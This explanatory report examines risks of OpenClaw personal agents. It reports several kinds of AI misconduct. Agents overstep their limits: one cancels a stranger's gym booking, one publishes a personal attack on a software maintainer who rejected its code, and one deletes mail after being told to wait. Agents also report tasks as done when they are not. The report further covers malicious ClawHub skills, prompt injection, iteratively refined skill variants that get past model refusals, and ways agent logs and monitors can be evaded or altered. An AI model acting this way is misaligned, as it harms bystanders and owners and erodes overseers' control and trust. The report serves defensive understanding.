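According to the April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenClaw lists the available skills in the model's prompt at the start of each session. The list gives each skill's name, description and location, so the model can open the full instructions when a task seems to need them. If a downloaded skill in the agent's workspace has the same name as a bundled one, OpenClaw uses the downloaded one, so the owner may be running somebody else's skill while believing it is the developers' own.

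Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw has given the minimum age as one week, while an unofficial guide, also titled *ClawHub*, puts it at 14 days. Either rule slows down someone who opens an account on impulse, but an organised group can open its accounts two weeks early. An account's age also does not show who controls it.

The owner can type the install command or have the agent install the add-on. Registry pages such as ClawHub's *Moderation*, which offers a skill for content moderators, include a ready-made prompt to paste into OpenClaw. The prompt includes an instruction to check with the owner before making broader changes to the computer, but this safeguard depends entirely on the model following the instruction.

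OpenClaw also comes with a skill for using ClawHub. The copy in Agent Skills' *ClawHub CLI* recommends it when the agent needs to "fetch new skills on the fly", while the copy in ClawKit's *clawhub* has the agent look for skills only "when explicitly requested". With the broader wording, and with the default permission to run shell commands, a model could decide during a scheduled check that it needs a PDF skill and install one while the owner is asleep. The security reports on ClawHub mostly concern skills that people chose themselves, so they don't help much in estimating how often this happens.

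### Why a text file is enough

If SKILL.md contains an instruction to run a command, the agent can run it with the owner's access, so a skill that contains no program can have the same effect as one that does. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, warns that the damage could extend to basically the entire system unless the owner sandboxes the agent.

A skill gets whatever access the agent already has, including to accounts where the owner is logged in, whereas a phone app has to request access to the camera or the contacts. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this as a lack of isolation between the skill and the agent's authority. OpenClaw advises users to treat other people's skills as "untrusted code" and read them before use.

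Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the networking company Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?". Its instructions had the agent send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without notifying the user. They also included a prompt injection meant to stop the model from applying its safety rules or asking the user first. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical.

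The nine problems are findings from a scan of the skill, not successful attacks, and Cisco used the test to announce the scanner. Cisco did not report which model ran the skill, how many times it tried, or what data left the machine. It did find that somebody had artificially pushed the skill to first place in the registry's ranking, which is useful to know when choosing a skill.

### ClawHavoc and the Atomic stealer

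In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them (12%) malicious and attributed 335 of those to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent named Alex narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated the findings.

The campaign's skills imitated tools people search for, such as YouTube summarisers, cryptocurrency trackers and connections to Gmail. Another 29 had names that were misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name. Their pages looked professional and listed a "prerequisite" to install, which was the malware. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* notes that OpenClaw's repeated name changes added to the confusion, and a newcomer could easily have mistaken a fake tool for an official one.

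On Windows, the prerequisite was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On Macs, it was the Atomic stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro, another security company, examined 39 skills that delivered a new variant of it, with a large overlap with Koi's list. The variant collected:

- the Mac's username and password, and the contents of the Apple keychain
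- documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and Apple Notes
- saved passwords, cookies and credit cards from 19 browsers
- cryptocurrency wallets, and Telegram and Discord messages

It did not take the .env files, where many programs keep the keys to their language models. Trend Micro could not explain this, but the omission suggests that these thieves wanted the owner's money more than the agent. One of the six skills outside the main campaign targeted the agent instead. It posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing the agent's credentials to an outside address.

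The outcome also depended on the model. Trend Micro reports that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped the installation, while GPT-4o either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The malware then had to get past a macOS security check, and it displayed a false dialogue box asking for the user's password. The theft probably worked best with the owner at the keyboard, since nobody would be there to type a password during an overnight run, although the box could still be on the screen when the owner returned.

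The ClawHavoc skills most relevant to agents that act unprompted posed as automatic updaters. According to Unit 42, they also set up a scheduled job on the computer, so the connection to the attackers continued after the owner removed the skill. A planted memory can similarly remain after its visible source is deleted.

The number of people the campaign harmed is much harder to determine. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one fake ClawHub tool that was still available at the time. Installation counts can be too high, because publishers can inflate a skill's popularity, or too low, because ClawHub's command-line tool reports installations only for logged-in users. Koi, Trend Micro and Unit 42 give no number of victims.

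### Five skills that passed the scans

ClawHub began scanning skills in February, and Unit 42 then looked for malicious ones that got through. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five that had been available for download at some point between February and May.

Two of the three skills were disguised as assistants for TradingView, a website for traders. They used the ClawHavoc trick of a false prerequisite to deliver a different Mac infostealer from a new server. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, although more than 300 earlier skills had used the same trick. The third skill delivered the Atomic stealer from a file that its author had padded to 22 megabytes, since many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available to download in mid-May.

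The other two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokerages. Before each answer, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time without updating the skill. The other, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand.

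ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not state how many skills it had examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the five. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so its reports and Koi's are not commercially independent of each other.

### Two experiments with OpenClaw

Criminals mostly reused one trick in early 2026, which made their skills easy to group and remove. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) took ten malicious skills and used an automated tool to keep adjusting each one in search of a variant that OpenClaw would carry out. The tool found working variants of all ten when OpenClaw used Kimi-K2.5, and of nine when it used Claude Opus 4.6. The tool could try again after each refusal, so these figures are not the success rate of a single attempt. They suggest that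 a model's refusal of one version offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

An attacker may not need to persuade anyone to choose the skill. When a user asks an agent to install a skill by name, the model has to turn that name into an exact address in the registry, and sometimes it invents one. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) found that for some skills and models this happened every time. Different models also tended to invent the same addresses, so an attacker could predict one and register it in advance.

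The researchers tested the whole sequence on OpenClaw's late-March version, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack. OpenClaw fetched the attacker's skill and ran the attacker's code in all ten trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the attack succeeded in eight with Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4 Codex, OpenClaw fetched the skill all ten times but ran the code in only four. Two smaller agents, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, failed in every trial with Sonnet 4.6. The rates were lower, between 20% and 65%, for coding assistants that fetched a falsely named software project, perhaps because models treat a skill as instructions to follow but a project only as something to download.

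Ten trials is a small sample, and the attack works best on names that models often get wrong. Since March, ClawHub has also added checks that an attacker's skill would have to pass.

Its install commands now include the publisher's name as well as the skill's, so the model doesn't have to guess if the owner copies the full name. But if the owner asks for "that popular PDF skill", the model may have to guess the publisher. In a similar task in the same study, models made up the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular GitHub projects.

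### What ClawHub changed

The first large change came in February, when OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. VirusTotal compares the files with known malware and uses a language model to summarise what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned all active skills daily. The developers also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had earlier found exposed OpenClaw installations, as lead security adviser.

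They called the scans "not a silver bullet" and warned that a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match any virus signature. Trend Micro had seen a related failure, in which VirusTotal rated a skill benign because the skill only linked to the malware, which was on another website.

Any signed-in user can also report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill after more than three people report it. This depends on users noticing a problem, which is unlikely with a skill like money-radar that gives plausible answers.

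On June 1 OpenClaw announced a stricter review process with the chip company NVIDIA. An AI reviewer called ClawScan now examines each new version of a skill before publication, using the results of several scanners. One of them, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. Every skill also gets a card describing its origin and abilities.

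OpenClaw also released the results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan had judged 206 malicious and 25,504, or 38%, suspicious. The three scanners whose results it used rarely agreed, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them, but almost half of the registry. OpenClaw says the scanners disagree because each looks for a different kind of risk. That is reasonable, since a skill that can delete files may be dangerous without being malicious. Still, an owner who sees a warning on more than one skill in three will probably start ignoring the warnings.

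According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, by November the public audit combined SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's risk analysis. VirusTotal, which had caught most of the malicious skills in the June data, is not among the three, and it is unclear whether it still runs in the background. The developers describe a "Pass" as reassuring but not a guarantee.

Before the gateway installs the extra programs that a skill needs, OpenClaw also scans for dangerous code on the owner's computer and by default stops the installation if it finds a critical problem. A misled agent could presumably avoid this check by downloading the programs through its shell.

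### Did malicious skills become rarer?

The published shares fell steeply during the first half of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Early February | Bitdefender, reported by Unit 42 | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| February 16 | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| June 1 | OpenClaw | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

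Part of the fall is probably real. The scans block known malware, and the crude ClawHavoc skills that dominated the early counts were easy to recognise once Koi had described them. The registry also grew more than twentyfold between the first count and the last, so the share would have dropped even if attackers had kept uploading at the same pace.

These counts measure different things. Koi's total of 824 seems to include everything it had found since its first audit, whereas OpenClaw examined the latest public versions after months of removals. The figure of 206 is also based on ClawScan's own verdicts, so it leaves out whatever ClawScan missed. At least one of Unit 42's five skills had a "Pass" from ClawHub in May, so a count based on such verdicts would have treated it as clean.

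None of these figures covers the second half of 2026, so they cannot show whether the decline continued. OpenClaw also does not normally disclose flaws in the ClawHub service unless they affected users or require users to act, so some may not be public. After ClawHub took down the malicious skills, Trend Micro found them on other skill websites and in OpenClaw's own GitHub archive. It counted more than 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub.

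### Approved lists and pinned versions

A company can avoid much of this by limiting its agents to fixed versions of skills it has reviewed, as Microsoft advises. Fixing, or "pinning", the version protects against a publisher who builds trust with a harmless skill and then releases a malicious update, but not against a skill that was malicious from the start. The table compares these measures with ClawHub's own scans and outbound filtering. Its entries are inferences from how each case worked, not test results.

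| Case | ClawHub's scans | Pinned version | Company's approved list | Outbound filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc | Passed one as late as May | No help | Stops it if the reviewer reads the instructions | Blocks the download from an unknown site |
| Advice changed from the publisher's server | Passed it | No help | Stops it if the reviewer objects to the outside list | Blocks the list |
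| Harmless skill with a malicious update | May catch the update | Keeps the old version | Delays the update until review | May block what the update does |
| Skill registered under an invented name | May catch it | No help | Stops it, since nobody approved the name | Allows the installation if ClawHub is a permitted site |

A company has to enforce such a list outside OpenClaw's ordinary settings because, as of April, OpenClaw's built-in allowlist covered only bundled skills, not downloaded ones. The company could keep reviewed copies in an internal folder and block access to ClawHub. The review is slow. Unit 42 recommends reading every source file line by line and comparing the skill's network connections with its documentation. A company that skipped this and relied on ClawHub's verdict would have approved a TradingView assistant that stole passwords.

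At home, an owner can do the same on a smaller scale by installing only two or three skills, reading each SKILL.md first, and avoiding the command that updates everything. ClawHub's separate command-line tool can pin versions, according to the unofficial guide. Koi offers a checker for known malicious skills. However, the checker is itself a skill that the owner has to trust, and Koi found fake security scanners among the malware.

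Reading an add-on works well when it is a page of plain instructions, but less well when it contains scripts. Two of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit were working search tools for Polymarket, a betting site. The line that gave an attacker control of the computer was around line 180 of otherwise ordinary code.

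## What have personal agents done that nobody asked for or attacked them into?

In a handful of public cases, an agent working for its owner took a step that the owner had not asked for, and usually somebody was worse off. As far as anyone can tell, no attacker was involved, unlike with the malicious Polymarket skills, which were written to take control of other people's computers. Of the three senses of "unprompted", these cases mostly involve the one in which the model chooses the step.

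### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked an OpenClaw agent to get him a place in a Pilates class that often filled up. Tidy (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* that the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had already managed Bird's email, calendar and restaurant bookings. The agent told Bird that it had booked classes months ahead, which the gym's rules did not allow.

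Bird then asked about moving up the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anybody's reservation. The agent removed the person in first place and reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't. Bird then had it write a report on the flaw and send a warning.

Accounts differ on how Bird worded the second request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. Tidy describes him wondering whether it could, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, also reports a question. The difference matters because the agent could have answered a question by describing the flaw. The agent called the removal a test ("I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1"), but it ran the test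 on a live system and had no way to reverse the removal. In either version, Bird had not asked it to remove anyone, though he already knew it had got round the gym's rules once.

The harm was small, since one gym member lost first place in a queue, and the evidence is thin. The events date from April 2026 but became widely known only on August 10, when ABC News in Australia reported them. Bird has since deleted his blog post and declined a BBC interview. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to requests for comment, according to *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026). ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, published a notice about the case a day after ABC's story, but the notice relied on that story and added no evidence.

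Many readers doubted the story because Bird sells AI products. That is a fair reason for caution, though the story doesn't make the technology look good. A more specific reason for doubt is that the published messages are the agent's own account of what it did. Agents sometimes report success when nothing has changed, and no record from the booking system appears to be public.

### An attack on a software maintainer

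The maintainer case is much better documented. In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name (Willison, 2026). The post ran to about 1,100 words and, as 404 Media reported, accused him of "gatekeeping".

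Shambaugh investigated the attack himself. His series on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. The operator also told it to create and manage its own scheduled jobs for nearly everything, including checking mentions and responding to comments. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

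The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not".

The file that set the agent's character described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to be an asshole, and not to leak private information. Everything else, according to the file, was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

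Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he gives evidence for each. The Shamblog shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, so it is very unlikely that a person typed everything by hand. The activity pattern is little evidence of who chose the subject of the post, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point.

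Other evidence is mixed. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. But the operator stayed silent for six days while the agent kept running, has never given a name, and has released no private logs. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists were behind it.

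The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative character file and then paid little attention, or the agent may have rewritten the file over time, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation to do so. The operator doesn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed, and says the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If posts there influenced its edits, outsiders unintentionally contributed to the attack.

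The operator had taken some of the precautions Microsoft recommends, including a sandboxed virtual machine and separate accounts. These protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, who spent hours that day writing a reply. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

### A deleted inbox and 500 messages

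Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, spent weeks letting OpenClaw sort a small test inbox. It worked well, so she let it sort her real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway, several hundred according to Windows Central. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and kill its processes.

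Yue infers that the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the older conversation and left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, and worrying because the failure would appear only after the owner had seen the same instruction work for weeks. She also thought she might have missed a line telling the agent to be proactive when she earlier deleted all the ones she could find. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

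TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. The main evidence is Yue's posts of February 23, 2026, which according to Krebs on Security (2026) included screenshots of her ordering the agent to stop. It is also unclear how much mail she lost, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly "tried" to delete it. Yue had little to gain by inventing a story about her own mistake, which Fortune (2026) says made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

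Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory to get approval before acting. The model can fail to follow that rule, as it can any saved rule. An account that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the damage, whatever happened to the instruction.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had a similar experience a few weeks earlier. His agent emailed him a news digest at 5.30 each morning without trouble. Then he gave it access to iMessage. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports his account that it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. The cause is unclear. A loop in the software could send hundreds of messages without any instruction from the model, in which case this was an ordinary bug in a program with unusually wide access.

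### The dating profile

A student named Luo told his new OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. According to AFP's *Hot bots* (2026), he then found it screening potential dates for him on Moltmatch.xyz, a site where agents look for partners on behalf of their owners. He hadn't told it to look for a partner, but he had told it to join "other platforms", and a dating site for agents is arguably one, so this is the weakest example of an agent exceeding its instructions. Luo got no matches and seems to have been the only person affected.

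AFP found a more serious problem on the same site. One of its most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. AFP spoke to Chong, so the misuse of her photographs is better established than almost anything else in these stories, but it is unclear who was responsible. An agent may have found the photographs while filling in a profile, or a person may have uploaded them, as in a familiar kind of fake account.

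### Agents of Chaos

Anecdotes like these leave out what the agents did the rest of the time. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and watched them for two weeks in early 2026. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and could use email, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions.

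Twenty AI researchers, encouraged to try to break things, then talked to the agents, so most of the failures the study describes began with another person's request. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information and could be fooled by people impersonating their owners. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another. These failures matter for anybody who lets strangers message an agent, but they are closer to the attacks on OpenClaw than to what happened to Yue's inbox.

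In some cases a request started the trouble, but the agent then did things nobody had asked for. One agent, facing a conflict over confidentiality, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Agents also got stuck in loops that consumed resources. In several cases they reported a task as complete when the state of the computer contradicted the report, so the gym agent's message that the cancellation "went through" is weaker evidence than it looks.

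The study reports eleven such cases and several failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing. The eleven cases don't show how often agents fail, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for unknown weaknesses. As they point out, a single example is often enough to demonstrate one.

The most surprising observation, however, was that the agents almost never planned and carried out work on their own. They had everything they needed to do so, including the heartbeat and a scheduler. To get an email account, for example, an agent could have written itself a list of steps and worked through it overnight. Instead, the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously.

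Broken software may be part of the reason. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and some agents had no working scheduler for the first few days. On February 10, partway through the study, the researchers installed a newer version that fixed some of the problems. They still saw no agent schedule its own work without explicit instructions, so the bugs can't be the whole explanation.

The MJ Rathbun case fits this finding better than it first appears to. The agent ran day and night on jobs it managed itself, but only because its operator had told it to create them. The operator apparently did not specify what the agent should do when somebody said no.

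### Testing the explanations

People have offered four main explanations for such behaviour: the owner's goal was vague, the agent had too much access, nothing reliably made it stop, or a person staged the event. The table compares each explanation with the five cases. Its entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | Vague goal | Broad access | No reliable stop | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
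| Gym | Clear goal, unstated limits | Mostly through the gym's own flaw | No approval step before the cancellation | Possible |
| Maintainer | Yes | No, only its own accounts | The operator told it not to ask | 25%, on Shambaugh's estimate |
| Inbox | No, the instruction was explicit | Yes, it could delete mail | The instruction and later orders both failed | Unlikely |
| iMessage | Unclear | Yes, including the owner's contacts | Apparently | No sign of it |
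| Dating profile | Yes | It could join new sites | Unclear | No sign of it in Luo's case |

Blaming vague instructions puts most of the responsibility on the owner, and it explains Yue's inbox least well, because the instruction there could hardly have been clearer. The goal in the gym case was clear enough too, but Bird didn't tell the agent not to take somebody else's place, a limit no human assistant would have needed to hear. ASD calls this specification gaming, where an agent technically achieves the objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. An owner can't prevent it by writing longer instructions, because no list can cover everything the agent shouldn't do.

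Broad access made the inbox and iMessage cases possible, and narrower permissions would have prevented or limited both. Broad access explains the other cases less well. MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account and a blog. The gym agent could cancel a stranger's reservation because the booking software didn't check whether it was allowed to, and no setting on Bird's computer would have changed that. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist who spoke to Information Age, thought fragile systems like the gym's were the real risk, since the agent had found a flaw that already existed.

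The lack of a reliable stop explains the most incidents. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at the third of six levels on a published scale of autonomy. Agents at that level can carry out parts of a task alone but can't reliably recognise when to hand it back to a person. If that rating is right, stopping them can't depend on the agents' own judgement. Yue put the stop in a prompt, which failed, and MJ Rathbun's operator discouraged the agent from asking. Bird learned of the cancellation only after it had happened. An approval step enforced by software might have prevented all three, provided it covered the particular action and the owner read the request before agreeing to it.

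It is hard to rule out that these stories were staged, because the public often has only one person's word for them. 404 Media regards agents as overhyped and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook clearly came from people pretending to be AI. But it would be odd if all five stories were invented, since no single motive fits them all and two embarrassed the people who told them. It is reasonable to doubt any one of them, especially the gym case, but that doubt doesn't show that agents never do such things.

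Better models may reduce the problem. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse to do what the gym agent did. Bird's agent used Claude Opus 4.6, as did two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, and stronger models have come out since. But a program that runs 48 times a day has many chances to hit an exception. During the same summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A more capable model is also better at finding flaws like the one in the gym's software, so it has to refuse more often to keep the risk the same.

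### What a handful of cases can show about frequency

These cases show that such things can happen with ordinary requests and fairly ordinary settings. How often they happen is unknown, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many runs end without incident. If 10,000 agents each made 48 scheduled checks a day, they would complete about 14 million runs in a month. If one run in a million went badly wrong, there would be about 14 incidents a month, far more than have become public. At a rate a hundred times lower, there would be fewer than two a year. The public record isn't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

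Publicity also distorts the record. Four of the five stories appeared in February 2026, in the weeks after OpenClaw became famous, and several involved people journalists were likely to notice, such as a safety director at Meta. The fifth took four months to reach a national news outlet. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox on June 18, nearly four months after her posts, based on one press report. It also groups similar events under the first reported incident, so the number of entries doesn't show how many events occurred.

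A single event can also look like several. The BBC, Axios, ASD and others described the gym case within days, and every account appears to trace back to Bird. PBS dated the request to August instead of April, so someone compiling incidents from news reports could easily list the case twice.

Underreporting is probably the larger error. A story reaches the press only if somebody notices the action, realises that an agent was responsible and is willing to talk. Yue saw her mail disappearing, and Shambaugh recognised the account as an agent's. The gym member at the top of the waiting list would have noticed losing the place but seen nothing to suggest that somebody else's agent had taken it.

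## Can an owner or a security team see what the agent is doing?

When an agent uses its owner's login, an online service receives much the same requests as it would from the owner. The gym's booking system therefore had little more chance of detecting the agent than the member who lost the place did.

The timing of an agent's activity can also resemble that of malware. Security staff detect some malware because it contacts its controller at regular intervals, a pattern called beaconing. An agent that contacts a model provider every 30 minutes produces the same pattern for a legitimate reason. An alert for this pattern would go off all day, and staff who silence it may miss real malware. At home, owners rarely check for the pattern because an agent running quietly in the background gives them no reason to look.

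### One run and six observers

The table compares the ordinary school-calendar run with one in which the agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, opens an address and runs a command. The entries are inferences from how each service normally works.

| Observer | Ordinary run | What changes if the agent is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No message | Still no message, if the agent reports nothing |
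| Home router | Connections from the laptop to the model provider, mail server and school | One more address |
| Internet provider | The same connections, but usually not which device made them | One more address |
| Company endpoint monitor | The gateway connecting to servers and writing files | The gateway starts a shell, which may start a download tool |
| Mail service | The owner's login reading new mail | Nothing, unless the agent sends or deletes mail |
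| Model provider | The text of every step | The stranger's instruction and the model's response to it |

Encryption hides the content of connections from the router and the internet provider. A new standard called Encrypted Client Hello can also hide the name of the website, although *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that address lookups and server addresses may still reveal it. Many services also share delivery networks, so one server address can belong to several unrelated sites.

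The endpoint monitor has the best chance of detecting the misled run if that run starts a new program. In the ordinary run, the mail, web and file tools can all work inside the gateway without starting a shell. A misled agent that used only those tools to send a file to a stranger would therefore look to the monitor much like one checking the school's website.

The model provider sees the agent's activity in the most detail. But to notice that the agent is following a stranger's instructions, the provider would have to distinguish them from the owner's, which the model has already failed to do.

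### The records on the computer

An owner who wants to know what OpenClaw did overnight has to open its records. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies.

The conversation transcripts were the most informative source. They contained the messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and sometimes how long a shell command took and whether it succeeded. Each scheduled job also had its own history of when it ran and how it ended, so an investigator could identify activity that did not follow a message from the owner. Deleting a conversation only renamed its file, so the text stayed on the disk.

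These records can still mislead an investigator. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md instead, so a search of the job list alone could miss the reminder. When the agent passed work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript showed the agent's instruction as a user's message. OpenClaw also didn't keep the complete text the model received at each step, and providers such as Anthropic and Google supplied only summaries of the model's reasoning. Those summaries may leave out what determined the model's choice.

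When OpenClaw's developers later began deleting uneventful heartbeats from the conversation, they presumably also removed the fullest record of runs that nobody had watched.

Version 2.0 added an audit ledger, which gives the owner one list of runs and tool actions across all conversations. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger keeps up to 100,000 entries for 30 days and never stores messages, web addresses, command text or results. After the misled run, it could show that the agent had used the web tool and the shell, but the owner would need the transcript to see which address it had opened and what command it had run. Records of messages sent and received are off by default.

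OpenClaw's command for one-off agent runs deletes each run's temporary folder afterwards, including the audit evidence, unless the owner chooses a folder to keep.

### Who can alter the records

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of March 5, 2026, and found that the audit log was stored in an ordinary writable folder. A compromised agent could therefore overwrite or delete the entries about itself. Ge recommends an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones.

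The weakness seems to remain, although the records have moved. The newer ledger is in a database on the gateway's computer, and the agent can apparently still reach it with shell commands by default. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on version 2.0.

Tampering has probably become harder to hide, because an agent that removed a tool call from its transcript would also have to remove the matching entry from the ledger. Gruber and Hilgert suggest also comparing the transcript with OpenClaw's runtime logs, since a tool call that appears only in the logs may be a sign of tampering. The version they studied, however, deleted runtime logs older than 24 hours whenever it restarted.

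A missing entry is weak evidence. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", because a crash, a storage failure or an overloaded queue can also lose entries. An owner could not easily tell a deleted entry from a lost one.

Keeping a copy of the logs on a separate system, as companies do with central logging, would help more than adding another log to the same disk. OpenClaw's developers advise anyone who needs a complete archive to use an external system, which can receive records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending log data. A compromised agent could still stop sending records or send false ones.

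A sandbox can also keep its own record of the agent's activity. NVIDIA describes one called OpenShell that logs each attempted outbound connection, including the destination, the program that made it and whether the sandbox allowed it. That log would contain the stranger's address, which OpenClaw's ledger leaves out.

### Microsoft's searches

Companies with Microsoft's security software can search the activity of all their computers at once. In February 2026 Microsoft published seven queries for finding agents and reviewing what they do. Two of them run the same search, one on computers and one in cloud containers, so the table combines them. The last two columns are inferences from the text of the queries.

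| What the query finds | If someone renames the program | If the agent is on a personal device |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" in their name or command line | Misses it | Misses it |
| Commands that install a ClawHub skill, rarest skills first | Still works | Misses it |
| New or changed extensions in the VS Code editor | Still works | Misses it |
| Apps with powerful permissions in company accounts | Still works | May find it, if it connects as such an app |
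| Agent programs that accept network connections | Misses it | Misses it |
| Agent programs that start a shell or a download tool | Misses it | Misses it |

Four of the seven queries depend on the same three names. An employee who installs Hermes Agent instead of OpenClaw evades those four queries, even without trying to hide anything. A company could add more names, but it would have to do so for every new agent and every private copy.

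A person still has to judge each match, as the last query shows. OpenClaw starts shells as part of its normal work, so Microsoft tells staff to separate expected automation from suspicious cases, such as a command that reads stored passwords or contacts an unusual address.

When an employee connects a work mailbox to an agent at home, the company has almost nothing to search. The best evidence is in the mail service, which may list the agent as a connected app or record sign-ins from the employee's home. If the agent reads mail through an ordinary browser session, even these records may look normal.

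A company's network defences can also miss what an agent is doing. Zheng and colleagues describe a test in which testers took control of an OpenClaw agent and told it to export sensitive tables from an internal database. The agent already had legitimate access to the network, and neither the firewall nor the intrusion detection system raised an alert.

### Telling an agent from ordinary software

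If names are unreliable, a company might look for behaviour instead, such as a program that stays connected to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that checking behaviour can't work on its own, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI.

The researchers tested the idea on one Windows laptop with 12 simulated agents and nine harmless workloads, three of them twins. Of two simple behavioural rules, one caught nine of the agents and the other caught ten. Each also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads: all three twins and an ordinary software installation. On the researchers' own computer, the broader rule also flagged the Windows desktop program.

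Canale and Soulis built a detector that also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service. In most of its runs it caught all 12 agents, even when one agent's program had been given the innocent name "updater", and it flagged none of the harmless workloads. These results make the detector look better than it is, because Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing some of its mistakes on the same tests, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started.

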